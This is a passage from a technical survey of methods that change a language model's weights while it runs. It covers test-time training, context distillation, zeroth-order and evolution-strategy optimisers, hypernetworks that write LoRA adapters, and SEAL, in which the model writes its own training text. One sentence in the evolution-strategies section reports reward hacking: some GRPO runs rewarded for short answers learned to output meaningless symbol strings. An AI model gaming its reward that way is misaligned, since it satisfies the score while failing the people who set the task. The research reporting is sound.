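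That session also caused the 38-point drop on GSM8K mentioned earlier. With a learning rate one-fifth as large, the model stored fewer than half as many facts, and its GSM8K score still fell 36 points. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not fall. The training mainly damaged longer written answers, perhaps because repeated training on a few sentences teaches the top layers to produce those sentences.

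Saka had much more success with a different objective, called context distillation. The task was to judge whether groups of three integers fit a hidden rule. The model first judged a set of new examples with the rule in its prompt. The software then removed the rule and trained a LoRA adapter until the model gave the same judgments without it.

Saka scored the judgments by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random example that fits the rule above one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 100 games, Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 without the rule, 0.84 with it in the prompt and 0.83 after distillation. A hybrid model scored 0.88 both with the rule in the prompt and after distillation. When the software instead trained Qwen3-8B on the text of the rule, the model could recite the rule perfectly but scored 0.50. The training loss rewarded only producing that text and did not measure performance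 on new examples.

In a similar experiment that updated the MLPs instead of an adapter, distillation changed GSM8K by no more than 1.5 points. Saka concludes that the objective, not the amount of change in the weights, determines whether the model keeps its general ability. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because it compares one distilled rule in an 8-billion-weight model with 30 facts in a 4-billion-weight one. A more aggressive version of distillation taught the model the rule almost perfectly, but lowered its score for following a different rule in its prompt from 0.77 to 0.59.

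An inquiry loop searched for the hidden rule. A program kept a list of 24 possible rules, selected the questions expected to be most informative, and used the model's judgments to update the probability of each rule. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the loop found the right rule in 80% of games. The model therefore contributed to the conclusion written into its weights, although the program supplied the candidate rules and controlled when the weights were updated.

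Distillation also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. On a test of legal reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% before any training and 65.5% after training on its own judgments. With 1,024 correct labels, it reached 77.5%.

### Training a model to benefit from its updates

Dynamic evaluation uses a model that was trained to work with fixed weights. A small example shows what that training leaves out. A network multiplies its input x by a slow weight s and a fast weight w, so its output is w·s·x. Every input is 1. The correct output is always 2 in half of the documents and always −2 in the other half. Before the network reads anything, both kinds of document are equally likely, so the best first guess is 0, and w starts at 0.

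In a document where the answer is 2, a network with w = 0 outputs 0 and has a loss of ½ × 2² = 2, whatever the value of s. Ordinary training therefore does not favor any value of s. But s determines how much the network learns from its first example. A gradient step with η = 0.1 changes w from 0 to 0.1 × 2 × s. If s = 1, the next output is 0.2 and the loss is 1.62. If s = 3, the next output is 1.8 and the loss is 0.02.

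An outer training loop can find the better value of s. It runs the inner step, measures the loss on the next example, and differentiates that loss with respect to s. At s = 1 the slope is −0.72, so the outer loop increases s. Increasing s too far makes the output overshoot; at s = 5 the output is 5 and the loss rises to 4.5. Computing the slope requires differentiating through the inner update, which itself contains a gradient. Researchers call the result a gradient of gradients.

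Suppose ℓₜ(W) is a language model's loss on token t with weights W, W₀ is its starting weights, and Wₜ₋₁ is its weights after updates on all earlier tokens. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓₜ(W₀). Training that prepares the model for these updates minimises the average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), which is the loss the model will have when its weights change as it reads a document.

Tandon and colleagues compared ordinary training with outer training on a transformer without attention. Such a model can use only the current token to predict the next one, so any information about earlier tokens must come from weight updates. The updates hardly helped after ordinary training, but after outer training the model predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention over the experiment's 128-token texts.

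### End-to-End Test-Time Training

TTT layers, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a small inner network on keys and values. They already have an outer loop, but each layer still reduces only its own local error.

Tandon and colleagues replaced these separate errors with the model's own next-token loss. Their system, TTT-E2E, processes a document in the following way:

1. The model reads a chunk of 1,000 tokens with its current weights. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so the computation per token does not grow with the document.
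2. The software computes the average next-token loss for the chunk at the top of the network.
3. A backward pass runs down through the top quarter of the layers and stops there.
4. A gradient step changes one MLP in each of those layers. A second MLP in the same layer stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.
5. The model reads the next chunk with the new weights.

The attention window has to be at least as long as a chunk, because until the update the model can use earlier tokens in the same chunk only through attention. The attention blocks stay fixed because updating them made the outer training unstable. Very small chunks also made it unstable, while larger ones gave worse predictions.

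During training, the software runs this procedure on each text, averages the losses from all chunks, and backpropagates through the sequence of updates to improve the starting weights. Keeping every intermediate version of the MLPs would take too much memory, so the software stores some and recomputes the others.

In a model with 760 million weights and contexts of 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.827 without updates, 2.819 with a simplified version of TTT layers, and 2.806 when the next-token loss replaced the layers' own errors. These differences are small but well above the 0.001 that Tandon and colleagues regard as noise. The final design had a loss of 2.805 and processed text twice as fast, because it updates fewer but larger MLPs.

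The number of updated layers matters more in long documents. In a 24-layer model, updating the top 6 or 12 layers let predictions improve with longer contexts as they do with full attention. Updating only one or three layers did not, presumably because their MLPs had too little room to store the context.

### Results and costs against full attention

The largest TTT-E2E model has 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. It had a lower loss than a full-attention model of the same size at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. The other efficient designs, including Gated DeltaNet, fell further behind full attention as the context grew.

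Most of this advantage comes from early tokens, and it exists even before the first gradient step, when the two models perform the same computation with different weights. Learning from the document therefore explains only part of it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights of TTT-E2E have to suit only the first chunk, because updates will prepare the model for the rest, while a fixed model's weights have to suit everything that might come later in the document.

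Full attention did far better on needle tests, which hide a short string in a long text and ask the model for it. In the easiest test, at 128,000 tokens, full attention found the string 99% of the time, compared with 6% for TTT-E2E and 7% for the same model design without updates. The 8,000-token window covers about 6% of the text, so the latter two probably succeed only when the string lies inside it. These results show no retrieval gains, though Saka describes TTT-E2E as reporting them.

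This failure suggests that outer training teaches a model to keep whatever information lowers the outer loss. In ordinary books, an odd string of characters rarely helps predict later pages, so preserving it when compressing the text does little to lower that loss.

TTT-E2E reads a context of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100 GPU. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026) reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens, since the computation per token stays constant for TTT-E2E but grows with context length for full attention. However, training TTT-E2E on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length at which most pretraining takes place, takes 3.4 times as long as training with full attention, partly because the usual fast attention software does not support gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues think that starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer would avoid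 most of this extra training time, but they did not test it.

Each conversation would also need its own copy of the changing MLPs. In the model with 760 million weights, each copy would contain 88 million weights and take up 176 MB in 16-bit form.

### In-Place Test-Time Training

Feng and colleagues (ICLR 2026) adapted existing models instead of training new ones. Their method uses the last matrix of selected MLPs as fast weights, so it can start from a released model's weights, and it leaves the model's attention unchanged. Saka updated the same kind of matrix, but without preparing the model.

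The key is the MLP's internal activation z, and the target v is a learned combination of the input vectors of nearby tokens, including later ones in the same chunk. After each chunk, the update adds η·v·zᵀ to the matrix W for every token in the chunk. This is a gradient step on −(Wz)·v, the same kind of loss as in linear attention. The update needs no backward pass. Because the gradient does not depend on the current W, a GPU can compute the updates for all chunks at once and then add them up in order.

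The target includes later tokens so that the update helps the model predict what comes next. Suppose a document mentions "Port Ellen" once, and "Port" appears again in a later chunk. If v was the vector for "Ellen", the update adds some of that vector to the MLP's output whenever z resembles the activation for "Port". When η is 0.1, the two activations have a dot product of 4, and the "Ellen" vector has length 1, the score for "Ellen" rises by 0.4. If the target had been the vector for "Port" itself, as in some earlier methods, the update would mainly have made "Port" more likely after "Port". Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single block, assuming that vectors for different words are almost at right angles and that unrelated tokens cancel out on average.

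The updates help only after further training. Feng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-weight model, on about 35 billion more tokens with the updates switched on, and a second copy on the same text without them. The table compares the two copies on RULER.

| Context length | Without updates | With In-Place TTT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 32,000 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
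| 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% |

At 64,000 tokens, the method also raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score from 81.6% to 83.7% and Qwen3-14B's from 67.9% to 70.6%. All of these models kept full attention, so the updates added to a memory that already covered the whole text.

In a stricter test, Feng and colleagues trained 4-billion-weight models from scratch with sliding-window attention. At 8,000 tokens, the updates raised the models' RULER score from 9.9% to 26.8%, still well below the 38.1% of a model with full attention and no updates. This is fairly good evidence that trained updates can retrieve information that attention can no longer reach, which neither Saka's untrained updates nor TTT-E2E did. The updates added negligible running time and memory in both kinds of model.

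### Changing what the updates store

Two methods from 2026 keep this general approach but change what the model learns to store. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) replaces the combination of nearby input vectors with the hidden state that the same layer computes for the next token. Unlike an input vector, that state reflects the token's context. In all four models tested, the method, TTT-NTP, raised the average RULER score over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens by 2.9 to 4.1 points compared with the released model.

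In-Place TTT scored 1.7 to 8.5 points below the same released models. This doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues' results, because the additional training here covered only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens. Ordinary training on the same text, without any updates at inference, also lowered the score for three of the four models. TTT-NTP and In-Place TTT also differ in more than their targets. Before TTT-NTP answers a question, it solves one regression over up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt, while In-Place TTT adds up its separate updates. In an experiment on Qwen3-4B that changed only the target, using the next hidden state as the target still scored at least five points higher than using combinations of nearby states.

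The form of the update mattered greatly in the same experiments. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the regression with a simple sum of products, the average for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 12.6%, compared with 55.8% for the released model. A few very common activations probably dominated the sum. On LongBench-v2, which uses real documents, TTT-NTP raised the same model's accuracy from 25.6% to 31.2%, or about 12 more correct answers out of 215.

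*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* changes the outer loss instead. Its training texts describe events in a simulated world, such as someone putting a key in a pantry and later moving it to a bedroom. After at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 other changes to the world, the software inserts a question about where the key is and trains the slow weights on the answer. It then discards both, so the model continues reading without them. Ordinary next-token training might never reward remembering where the key is, because that information isn't needed to predict the events in between.

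Compared with further training on the events alone, adding the questions raised BABILong accuracy from 25.6% to 31.1% in LaCT, a model with a nonlinear fast-weight memory. In DeltaNet, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 22.5%, which could be due to chance. DeltaNet's score on finding single needles rose more clearly, from 80.2% to 83.5%. But each result comes from one training run, and training on the questions also taught the models to give short answers, so the experiments do not establish that the delay itself caused the gains.

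### Which conditions the updates meet

TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP meet every condition for the strict claim except that the model doesn't choose its updates, although the last two use an objective local to one layer. Designers fix the loss, the layers, the chunk size and the learning rate, and an update follows every chunk whether or not it is useful. The model has some indirect influence because its slow weights determine how strongly a passage changes the fast ones. But outer training set the slow weights before the model saw the document, and nothing the model writes can cancel an update or request an extra one.

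A rule that automatically decides how much to learn from each chunk is easy to add but hard to make useful. When Saka scaled each step by how surprising the text was, the gain in Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.171 to 0.144 nats, about what a constant rate half as large would give. In court opinions, the most surprising tokens were docket numbers, which barely help predict the rest of the text.

The changes are also temporary. Feng and colleagues restore the original weights after each document, and Ouyang and colleagues do so after each answer. Resetting prevents one text from affecting the next, but it also means that the weights retain nothing from what the model has read.

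TTT-E2E learns from text that the model itself has written. Once the model has produced enough tokens to fill a chunk, the software takes a gradient step on them. These steps cancel out on average, so they don't teach the model to write better, but a single step can still act as a memory of what the model wrote. In a limited test with 8,000 generated tokens, another language model assigned the results a higher probability than text from a full-attention model. Tandon and colleagues also read about 20 samples, which seemed reasonable to them.

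They also suggest, but have not tested, letting the model filter or rephrase a passage before the software trains on it. The model would then choose part of the material for its own update, though the schedule and the loss would remain fixed.

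## Computing or replacing the update without a backward pass

In-Place TTT avoids a backward pass only because its objective is local. When the objective is a model's final loss, researchers have tried estimating the gradient from changes in the loss, predicting the signals that a backward pass would deliver, and training a second network to produce the update directly. All of these approaches still need an objective, although a network that produces updates may need one only during its own training.

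### Measuring the slope in one direction

Forward passes can measure how the loss changes when all the weights move together in some direction z, a list with one random entry per weight. Forward-mode differentiation does this exactly by computing a rate of change alongside every number in the forward pass. In the small network from the first section, suppose w₁ rises at a rate of 1 and w₂ falls at a rate of 1. Then h rises at a rate of 1, y rises at 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the loss changes at −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. The gradients from the backward pass, −2 for w₁ and −0.5 for w₂, give the same rate: −2 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = −1.5.

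Forward mode needs no stored activations, but it doesn't save arithmetic. Each multiplication of a matrix by an activation needs two more, one for the change in the matrix and one for the change in the activation. That brings the total to about 6N operations per token, the same as a forward and a backward pass together. This produces only one slope, whereas a backward pass produces one for every weight.

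A two-point estimate gets nearly the same slope from two ordinary forward passes. The software adds a small multiple of z to the weights and measures the loss, then subtracts the same multiple from the original weights and measures it again:

g ≈ z · [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

Here θ is the list of weights and ε is a small number. The difference in loss divided by 2ε is the slope along z, and multiplying that slope by z gives an estimate of the full gradient g.

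For L = ½‖θ‖², half the sum of the squared weights, the true gradient at θ = (1, 2) is (1, 2). With z = (1, −1) and ε = 0.1, the losses at θ + εz and θ − εz are 2.41 and 2.61, so the slope is −0.2 / 0.2 = −1 and the estimate, slope times z, is (−1, 1). With z = (1, 1), the slope is 3 and the estimate is (3, 3). The two estimates average to the true gradient, (1, 2), but neither is much use alone, because (−1, 1) has the wrong sign for the first weight and (3, 3) gives that weight three times its true gradient.

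### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

The estimate for weight i is zᵢ(z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + …). If every entry of z is 1 or −1, the estimate equals gᵢ plus every other weight's gradient with a random sign. Averaging over many random directions cancels these other terms, but with a single direction they remain as noise. With d weights, the noise is √(d − 1) times as long as the gradient. In the example, where d = 2, the two are equally long. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise is about 84,000 times as long as the gradient. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) attributes slow and unstable training in billion-weight models to this noise.

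Two-point estimates can make learning much slower. On the loss ½‖θ‖², one exact gradient step of size 1 reaches the minimum. With two-point estimates, the best step size is 1/d, and a step removes on average only 1/d of the loss. Starting from (1, 2), where the loss is 2.5, steps of size 0.5 along the two estimates lead to losses of 2.25 and 0.25. The average is 1.25, half the starting loss. With 7 billion equally important weights, a step would remove on average one part in 7 billion of the loss.

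Pretrained language models do far better than this, probably because most directions in weight space have little effect on any one task. If only a hundred directions affect the loss, noise in the others is harmless, and an average step removes about a hundredth of the loss regardless of how many weights the model has. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence from Liang and colleagues that fine-tuning losses curve in only a few dimensions.

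Perturbing fewer numbers also reduces the noise relative to the gradient. Perturbing ten prompt vectors of 4,096 numbers each, in the style of *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, gives noise about 200 times as long as the gradient. Forward-only estimates therefore suit activations and prompts better than whole sets of weights.

### MeZO and its successors

Malladi and colleagues brought two-point estimates to language models in 2023 with an optimiser called MeZO. Storing z for a model with 70 billion weights would take as much memory as the model, so MeZO stores only the seed of its random number generator and regenerates z whenever it needs to add or subtract it. This reduces fine-tuning memory to roughly a quarter of what gradient methods need, according to *AGZO* (2026). Each step takes two forward passes, or about 4N operations per token, which is less computation than a step with backpropagation,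 but the total is high because MeZO needs many steps.

Later work tries to get more out of each forward pass:

- *GRZO* (2026) gives each example in a batch its own random direction while still running only two forward passes. It adds 0.5% to the memory of forward passes alone, and each step takes 23% longer than one of MeZO's.
- *AdaMeZO* (2026) adds running averages like Adam's. It reached MeZO's final loss with about 70% fewer forward passes on three models of up to 3 billion weights.
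- *StructZO* (2026) tries many directions per step but picks them from a smaller space that the model's activations suggest. It reports results close to those of Adam with real gradients.

MeZO would be awkward to run inside a live service, because it perturbs the shared weights while it measures the loss.

### Evolution strategies

Before each update, an evolution strategy makes copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model's weights towards the changes that scored well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) writes the update as θ ← θ + α·(1/N)·Σ r̂ₙεₙ, where εₙ is the random change in copy n, r̂ₙ is that copy's normalised reward, N is the number of copies and α is the step size. Fan and colleagues' weight-editing model also compared scores, but it reasoned about which edits to try instead of drawing them at random.

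The method uses only scores, so it works even though gradients cannot pass through sampled tokens. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever a weight θ is above 0, and θ is currently −0.2. The score is 0, and a tiny change in θ leaves it at 0. If the software changes θ by 0.5 in each direction, the copy at 0.3 scores 1 and the copy at −0.7 scores 0, so the update raises θ. With changes of 0.1, both copies would score 0, and θ would not be updated. Policy-gradient methods can learn from the same scores, but they need a backward pass through the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

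The score can also depend on several answers at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to train a model with a score that compared its answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knew. These two answers come from independent inputs, so no single chain of derivatives connects them.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies per update. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. The table compares the results with those of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and updates the weights by backpropagation.

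| Model | Before training | GRPO, 30 answers | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across all seven models in the study, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points and GRPO raised it by 21.4. Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model but used a single setting for evolution strategies, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour their method. However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) did not reproduce this lead, possibly because the two groups implemented and configured GRPO differently. In its experiments, evolution strategies came within 3–4 points of GRPO but did not beat it. It seems safer to conclude that the two methods perform about equally well.

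The same replication found that evolution strategies made the models forget more. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, the proposed explanation is that the updates are larger and spread over more of the weights. This fits the argument about noise, because random changes in directions that don't matter for Countdown may still matter for other tasks.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for giving short answers. Some GRPO runs learned to write brief strings of meaningless symbols, while the runs with evolution strategies did not. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick earns little reward when most nearby versions of the model can't perform it. Each evolution strategies run scored 30 copies of the model per update for 1,000 updates, or 30,000 versions in total.

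### Making a large population affordable

Scoring many copies of a model is slow when each has its own full set of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives each copy a random low-rank change, in the same form as a LoRA adapter. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a rank-1 change takes 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. A GPU can then run all the copies in one batch, as it does when serving different users' adapters together. The method, EGGROLL, runs at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batch inference. Adding up many low-rank changes gives a full-rank update, so training is not limited to what a single low-rank adapter can express.

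Sarkar and colleagues also show that the random changes must get smaller as models grow. A change of size σ to each of d weights moves the model a distance of about σ√d, so the update approaches the true gradient only if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. Otherwise the copies land outside the region where the gradient is reliable, and for some losses the update grows without limit.

The largest experiment used EGGROLL to train RWKV-7, a recurrent language model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025, but only from 11% to 13% on a harder competition, HMMT 2025. GRPO did not fit in memory at this size, so there is no direct comparison. In a test on a single GPU with a 1.5-billion-weight model, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO 23% in the same running time. EGGROLL had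 enough memory to generate 1,024 answers at once, and GRPO only 64. A recurrent model helps because it has no growing key-value cache to take up memory. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed similarly.

Evolution strategies need much more compute when a model has no earlier training. Sarkar and colleagues used them to train a small recurrent model from scratch, with a population of about a million. The model predicted text better than a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58). But training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and a model trained with a population of 2 did far worse.

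These methods can update a deployed model without stored activations, gradient recording or backward kernels, and they work with low-precision number formats. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, improved a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights that at first could not solve any GSM8K problems. However, the objective is harder to supply, because the software must compare scores from differently altered copies of the model. One user's rating of one answer is therefore not enough to estimate a gradient. Something outside the model must still choose the scoring rule and write the result into the weights.

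### Predicting the backward signal

A costate is the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output, such as dL/dh = −2 in the small network. The gradient for a layer's weights is the layer's costate times its input, and the forward pass already provides the input. A network that could predict costates would therefore supply the missing factor in the update.

Liu and Liu train such a predictor in GradLev, though mainly to speed up training. Their language model changes its weights after every token, so training normally has to process tokens one at a time. Knowing the costates removes this restriction. In the version they tested on language, the weights at any position are the starting weights minus a running total of η·g·xᵀ over earlier tokens, where g is the costate and x is the layer's input.

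Suppose a single weight starts at 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the first three inputs are 1, 2 and 1 and their costates are −1, −0.5 and 0.2, the updates are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.02. The weight is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at the three tokens and 0.68 afterwards. A GPU can compute all these running totals in parallel by combining neighbouring terms, then neighbouring groups, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,024 tokens.

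Each training step has four parts:

1. The predictor, a small transformer, guesses the costates for all tokens at once. It can use the actual next token, because each guess affects only the weights at later positions.
2. The main model computes the running totals from these guesses and predicts every token with the weights for its position.
3. A backward pass through those weights, also parallel across tokens, gives the costates that the predictor should have produced.
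4. The software trains the main model on its prediction loss and the predictor on the squared difference between guessed and actual costates.

If the guessed costates are exact, the result matches token-by-token learning. Liu and Liu prove this and check it in a small network with true costates, where the outputs differ only by rounding error. A wrong costate changes the weights for all later tokens. In one of their examples, the error in the learning process can be arbitrarily large even though the guess is close to its target.

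The main experiment adapted only the last MLP of the 300-million-weight model. After training on 29.5 billion tokens, the model using the parallel method had a loss of 2.5707 nats per token, compared with 2.5726 for a model that updated every 256 tokens and 2.5733 for one with fixed weights. Their average accuracy on eight tests was 50.99%, 50.81% and 50.77% respectively, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Liu and Liu report no speed measurements, so it is unclear how much time the parallel method saves after subtracting the time the predictor takes. The predictor adds about 30 million weights during training.

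GradLev also does not remove the backward pass from deployment, because Liu and Liu discard the predictor after training. Keeping the predictor during deployment would avoid the backward pass but make the updates approximate. Liu and Liu do not test GradLev this way, though Jaderberg and colleagues explored predicted gradients in 2017 under the name synthetic gradients. The predictor would still need true costates during its training and the actual next token as a target during use.

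### Networks that write adapters

A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. In recent systems, it reads a document or a task description and produces a LoRA adapter in one forward pass. The backward passes happen earlier, when the hypernetwork is trained. *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes inserting each generated adapter into a frozen language model, computing a loss, and backpropagating through the model and the adapter into the hypernetwork. After training on enough examples, the hypernetwork can produce a useful adapter for a text it has not seen before.

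In the small network with x = 1 and w₂ = 2, the output is 2w₁, so the right weight for a target t is t/2. A hypernetwork could learn this rule and immediately set w₁ to 1 for a target of 2, whereas each gradient step of size 0.1 removes only 40% of the remaining error. But if someone later changed w₂ to 3, the hypernetwork would still set w₁ to 1, and the output would be 3 instead of 2. Gradient steps would correct this because each is computed from the current error.

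Charakorn and colleagues' Text-to-LoRA (2025) uses one shared MLP to generate each layer's adapter from a task description. *LatentSkill* (2026) points out that this method does not explicitly model how the layers affect each other. Their later system, Doc-to-LoRA (2026), turns a document into an adapter so that the model can answer questions without rereading the document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains that Doc-to-LoRA learns to perform context distillation. Saka's distillation used gradient steps to train a new adapter for every rule, while Doc-to-LoRA needs a single pass. *Encode Once, Answer Many* also introduces CLIK, which generates the adapters for all layers jointly.

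*SHINE* (2026) comes closer to self-modification. The language model reads a document followed by special memory tokens, and a hypernetwork converts the memory tokens' hidden states at every layer into an adapter for the same model. The model's own activations therefore determine how its weights change, though a fixed procedure controls when the adapter is produced and which matrices it affects.

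*vSFT* (2026) repeats the process while an agent works. A supervisor comments on the agent's performance in ordinary language, and a hypernetwork uses the comments to update the agent's weights. Nobody has to turn the feedback into a numerical loss at that point, but the quality of the comments and the hypernetwork's earlier training limit how good the updates can be.

Storing a separate adapter for every document becomes impractical when documents keep arriving, but combining adapters is difficult. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters generated by a hypernetwork for different documents point in similar directions, while adapters trained directly by gradients are nearly at right angles to each other. Adding generated adapters together may therefore cause the same kind of interference as storing several values under similar keys. Merging the hypernetwork's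 internal vectors and generating one adapter from the result consistently worked better than merging the finished adapters.

### Program-as-Weights

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters for small text tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as spotting urgent messages or repairing malformed data. One model with 4 billion weights rewrites the user's description of the task and adds a few examples. A second model of the same size reads both versions in one forward pass, and the system averages its hidden states into a single vector. From this vector, a small network computes how to mix a library of shared matrices into an adapter. The adapter has about 38.5 million weights and is used with a frozen Qwen3 model that has 600 million.

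The mixing instructions are only about 25,000 numbers (64 for each half of the adapter, for seven matrices in each of 28 layers), so the system selects from a restricted family of adapters instead of setting 38.5 million values independently. This restriction doesn't seem to hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues tried several more flexible designs in a smaller training run, where they scored between 55.6% and 60.3%, compared with 62.2% for the simple one. The researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

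Generating the adapter takes 0.15 seconds, and the whole process, including the rewriting and compression, takes 2.3 seconds on a server with two H100 GPUs. The compressed adapter is 23 MB. Training the system took about 72 hours on three GPUs, using 10 million examples written by GPT-5.2.

The table gives the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference answer. FuzzyBench is the test set that accompanies the training data, though its task descriptions do not appear in training. The other column covers 1,618 descriptions that users submitted to a public demo.

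| System | FuzzyBench | Users' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompt only | 9.8% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary fine-tuning on the training data | 58.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3-0.6B, generated adapters | 73.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 68.7% | 51.9% |

The adapters greatly improve the small model on both sets, but on users' tasks it no longer outperforms the model fifty times its size. Another open model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 85.5% on FuzzyBench from a prompt alone. Exact matching also misses correct answers that are formatted differently. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 outputs for users' tasks by hand and judged 65 correct, although only 48 matched exactly.

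Of 20 training outputs examined closely, 8 were perfect. The small model often gave text positions that were off by a few characters and had trouble building structured data in several steps. The method also converted only 18.1% of formula images into correct LaTeX code, compared with 39.1% for an earlier version that generated cached keys and values instead of a LoRA adapter. Zhang and colleagues think that long examples in the rewritten description leave the small model too little room for the task. They tested only tasks with one input and one output, so it is unknown whether generated adapters can support long chains of reasoning.

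Switching to a different small model requires retraining the generator, for the same reason that changing w₂ broke the learned rule in the small network. For one fixed model, generated adapters avoid most of the obstacles to updating weights in service. They need no backward pass or optimiser memory at inference, they leave the shared weights unchanged, and serving engines can already load them. However, the generator produces an adapter without testing whether it works. A follow-up system, *Compile by Training* (2026), starts from the generated adapter and trains it further on examples from a teacher model, which again requires a loss and a backward pass.

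## Models that decide what to change in their own weights

In nearly all the systems described so far, engineers decide when a model's weights change and what the change should achieve. In a few recent experiments, a language model makes part of that decision by writing text or code. Irie and colleagues' self-referential matrices also determine their own updates, but through fixed arithmetic at every token. SEAL uses gradients and lets the model make some of the choices, while Fan and colleagues' system lets the model make most of them but does not allow gradients.

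### Writing the training text

A model learns surprisingly little from a passage when software simply trains it on the passage. When Zweiger and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and then asked about the passage without showing it, accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Their system, SEAL, has the model rework the material first. For each passage, an inner loop runs as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of implications, which can include consequences and restatements.
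2. Software trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without having it in the prompt.

An outer loop uses reinforcement learning to improve the lists. In each round, the model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the software trains a separate adapter on each list. Suppose the five adapted models for one passage answer 30%, 40%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the questions correctly. The software keeps only the third list and trains the model to write lists more like it.

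The list consists of sampled tokens, so no gradient passes from the test score back to it. The software uses the score only to choose which list the model is trained to imitate. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, but training was unstable. A list's value depends on the weights it will train, so a score from an earlier version of the model may no longer hold. The software therefore generates and scores new lists in every round.

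The table gives accuracy on questions about the passages. In the last column, a single training run covered 200 passages.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and lists by the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and lists after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

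On single passages, writing any list at all produced about half of the 14-point gain, and the outer loop added the rest. The model's lists then worked as well as lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With 200 passages, the outer loop added only 2.8 points, or about 27 of the 974 questions.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. A model with 1 billion weights wrote settings instead of training text. It chose how to rotate, flip or resize the examples to make more training data, and set the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and which tokens the loss covered. The outer loop raised the share of attempts that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%.

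Those percentages represent 8 and 29 successes out of 40, from five attempts at each of eight test puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with well-chosen settings, and a hand-tuned configuration scored 100%. That configuration came from earlier work that used the same settings for every puzzle, so SEAL may have learned one generally good configuration rather than how to choose settings for each puzzle.

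Scoring one list or configuration takes 30 to 45 seconds because the software has to train and test a model each time. Two rounds, each with five lists for each of 50 passages, require 500 evaluations, or roughly four to six hours if they run one after another. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is still in its context, but they did not try it.

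When the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this, and the model can't decline an update to avoid it. Zweiger and colleagues imagine a later version that decides partway through its reasoning whether to update its weights.

### A stronger model as the editor

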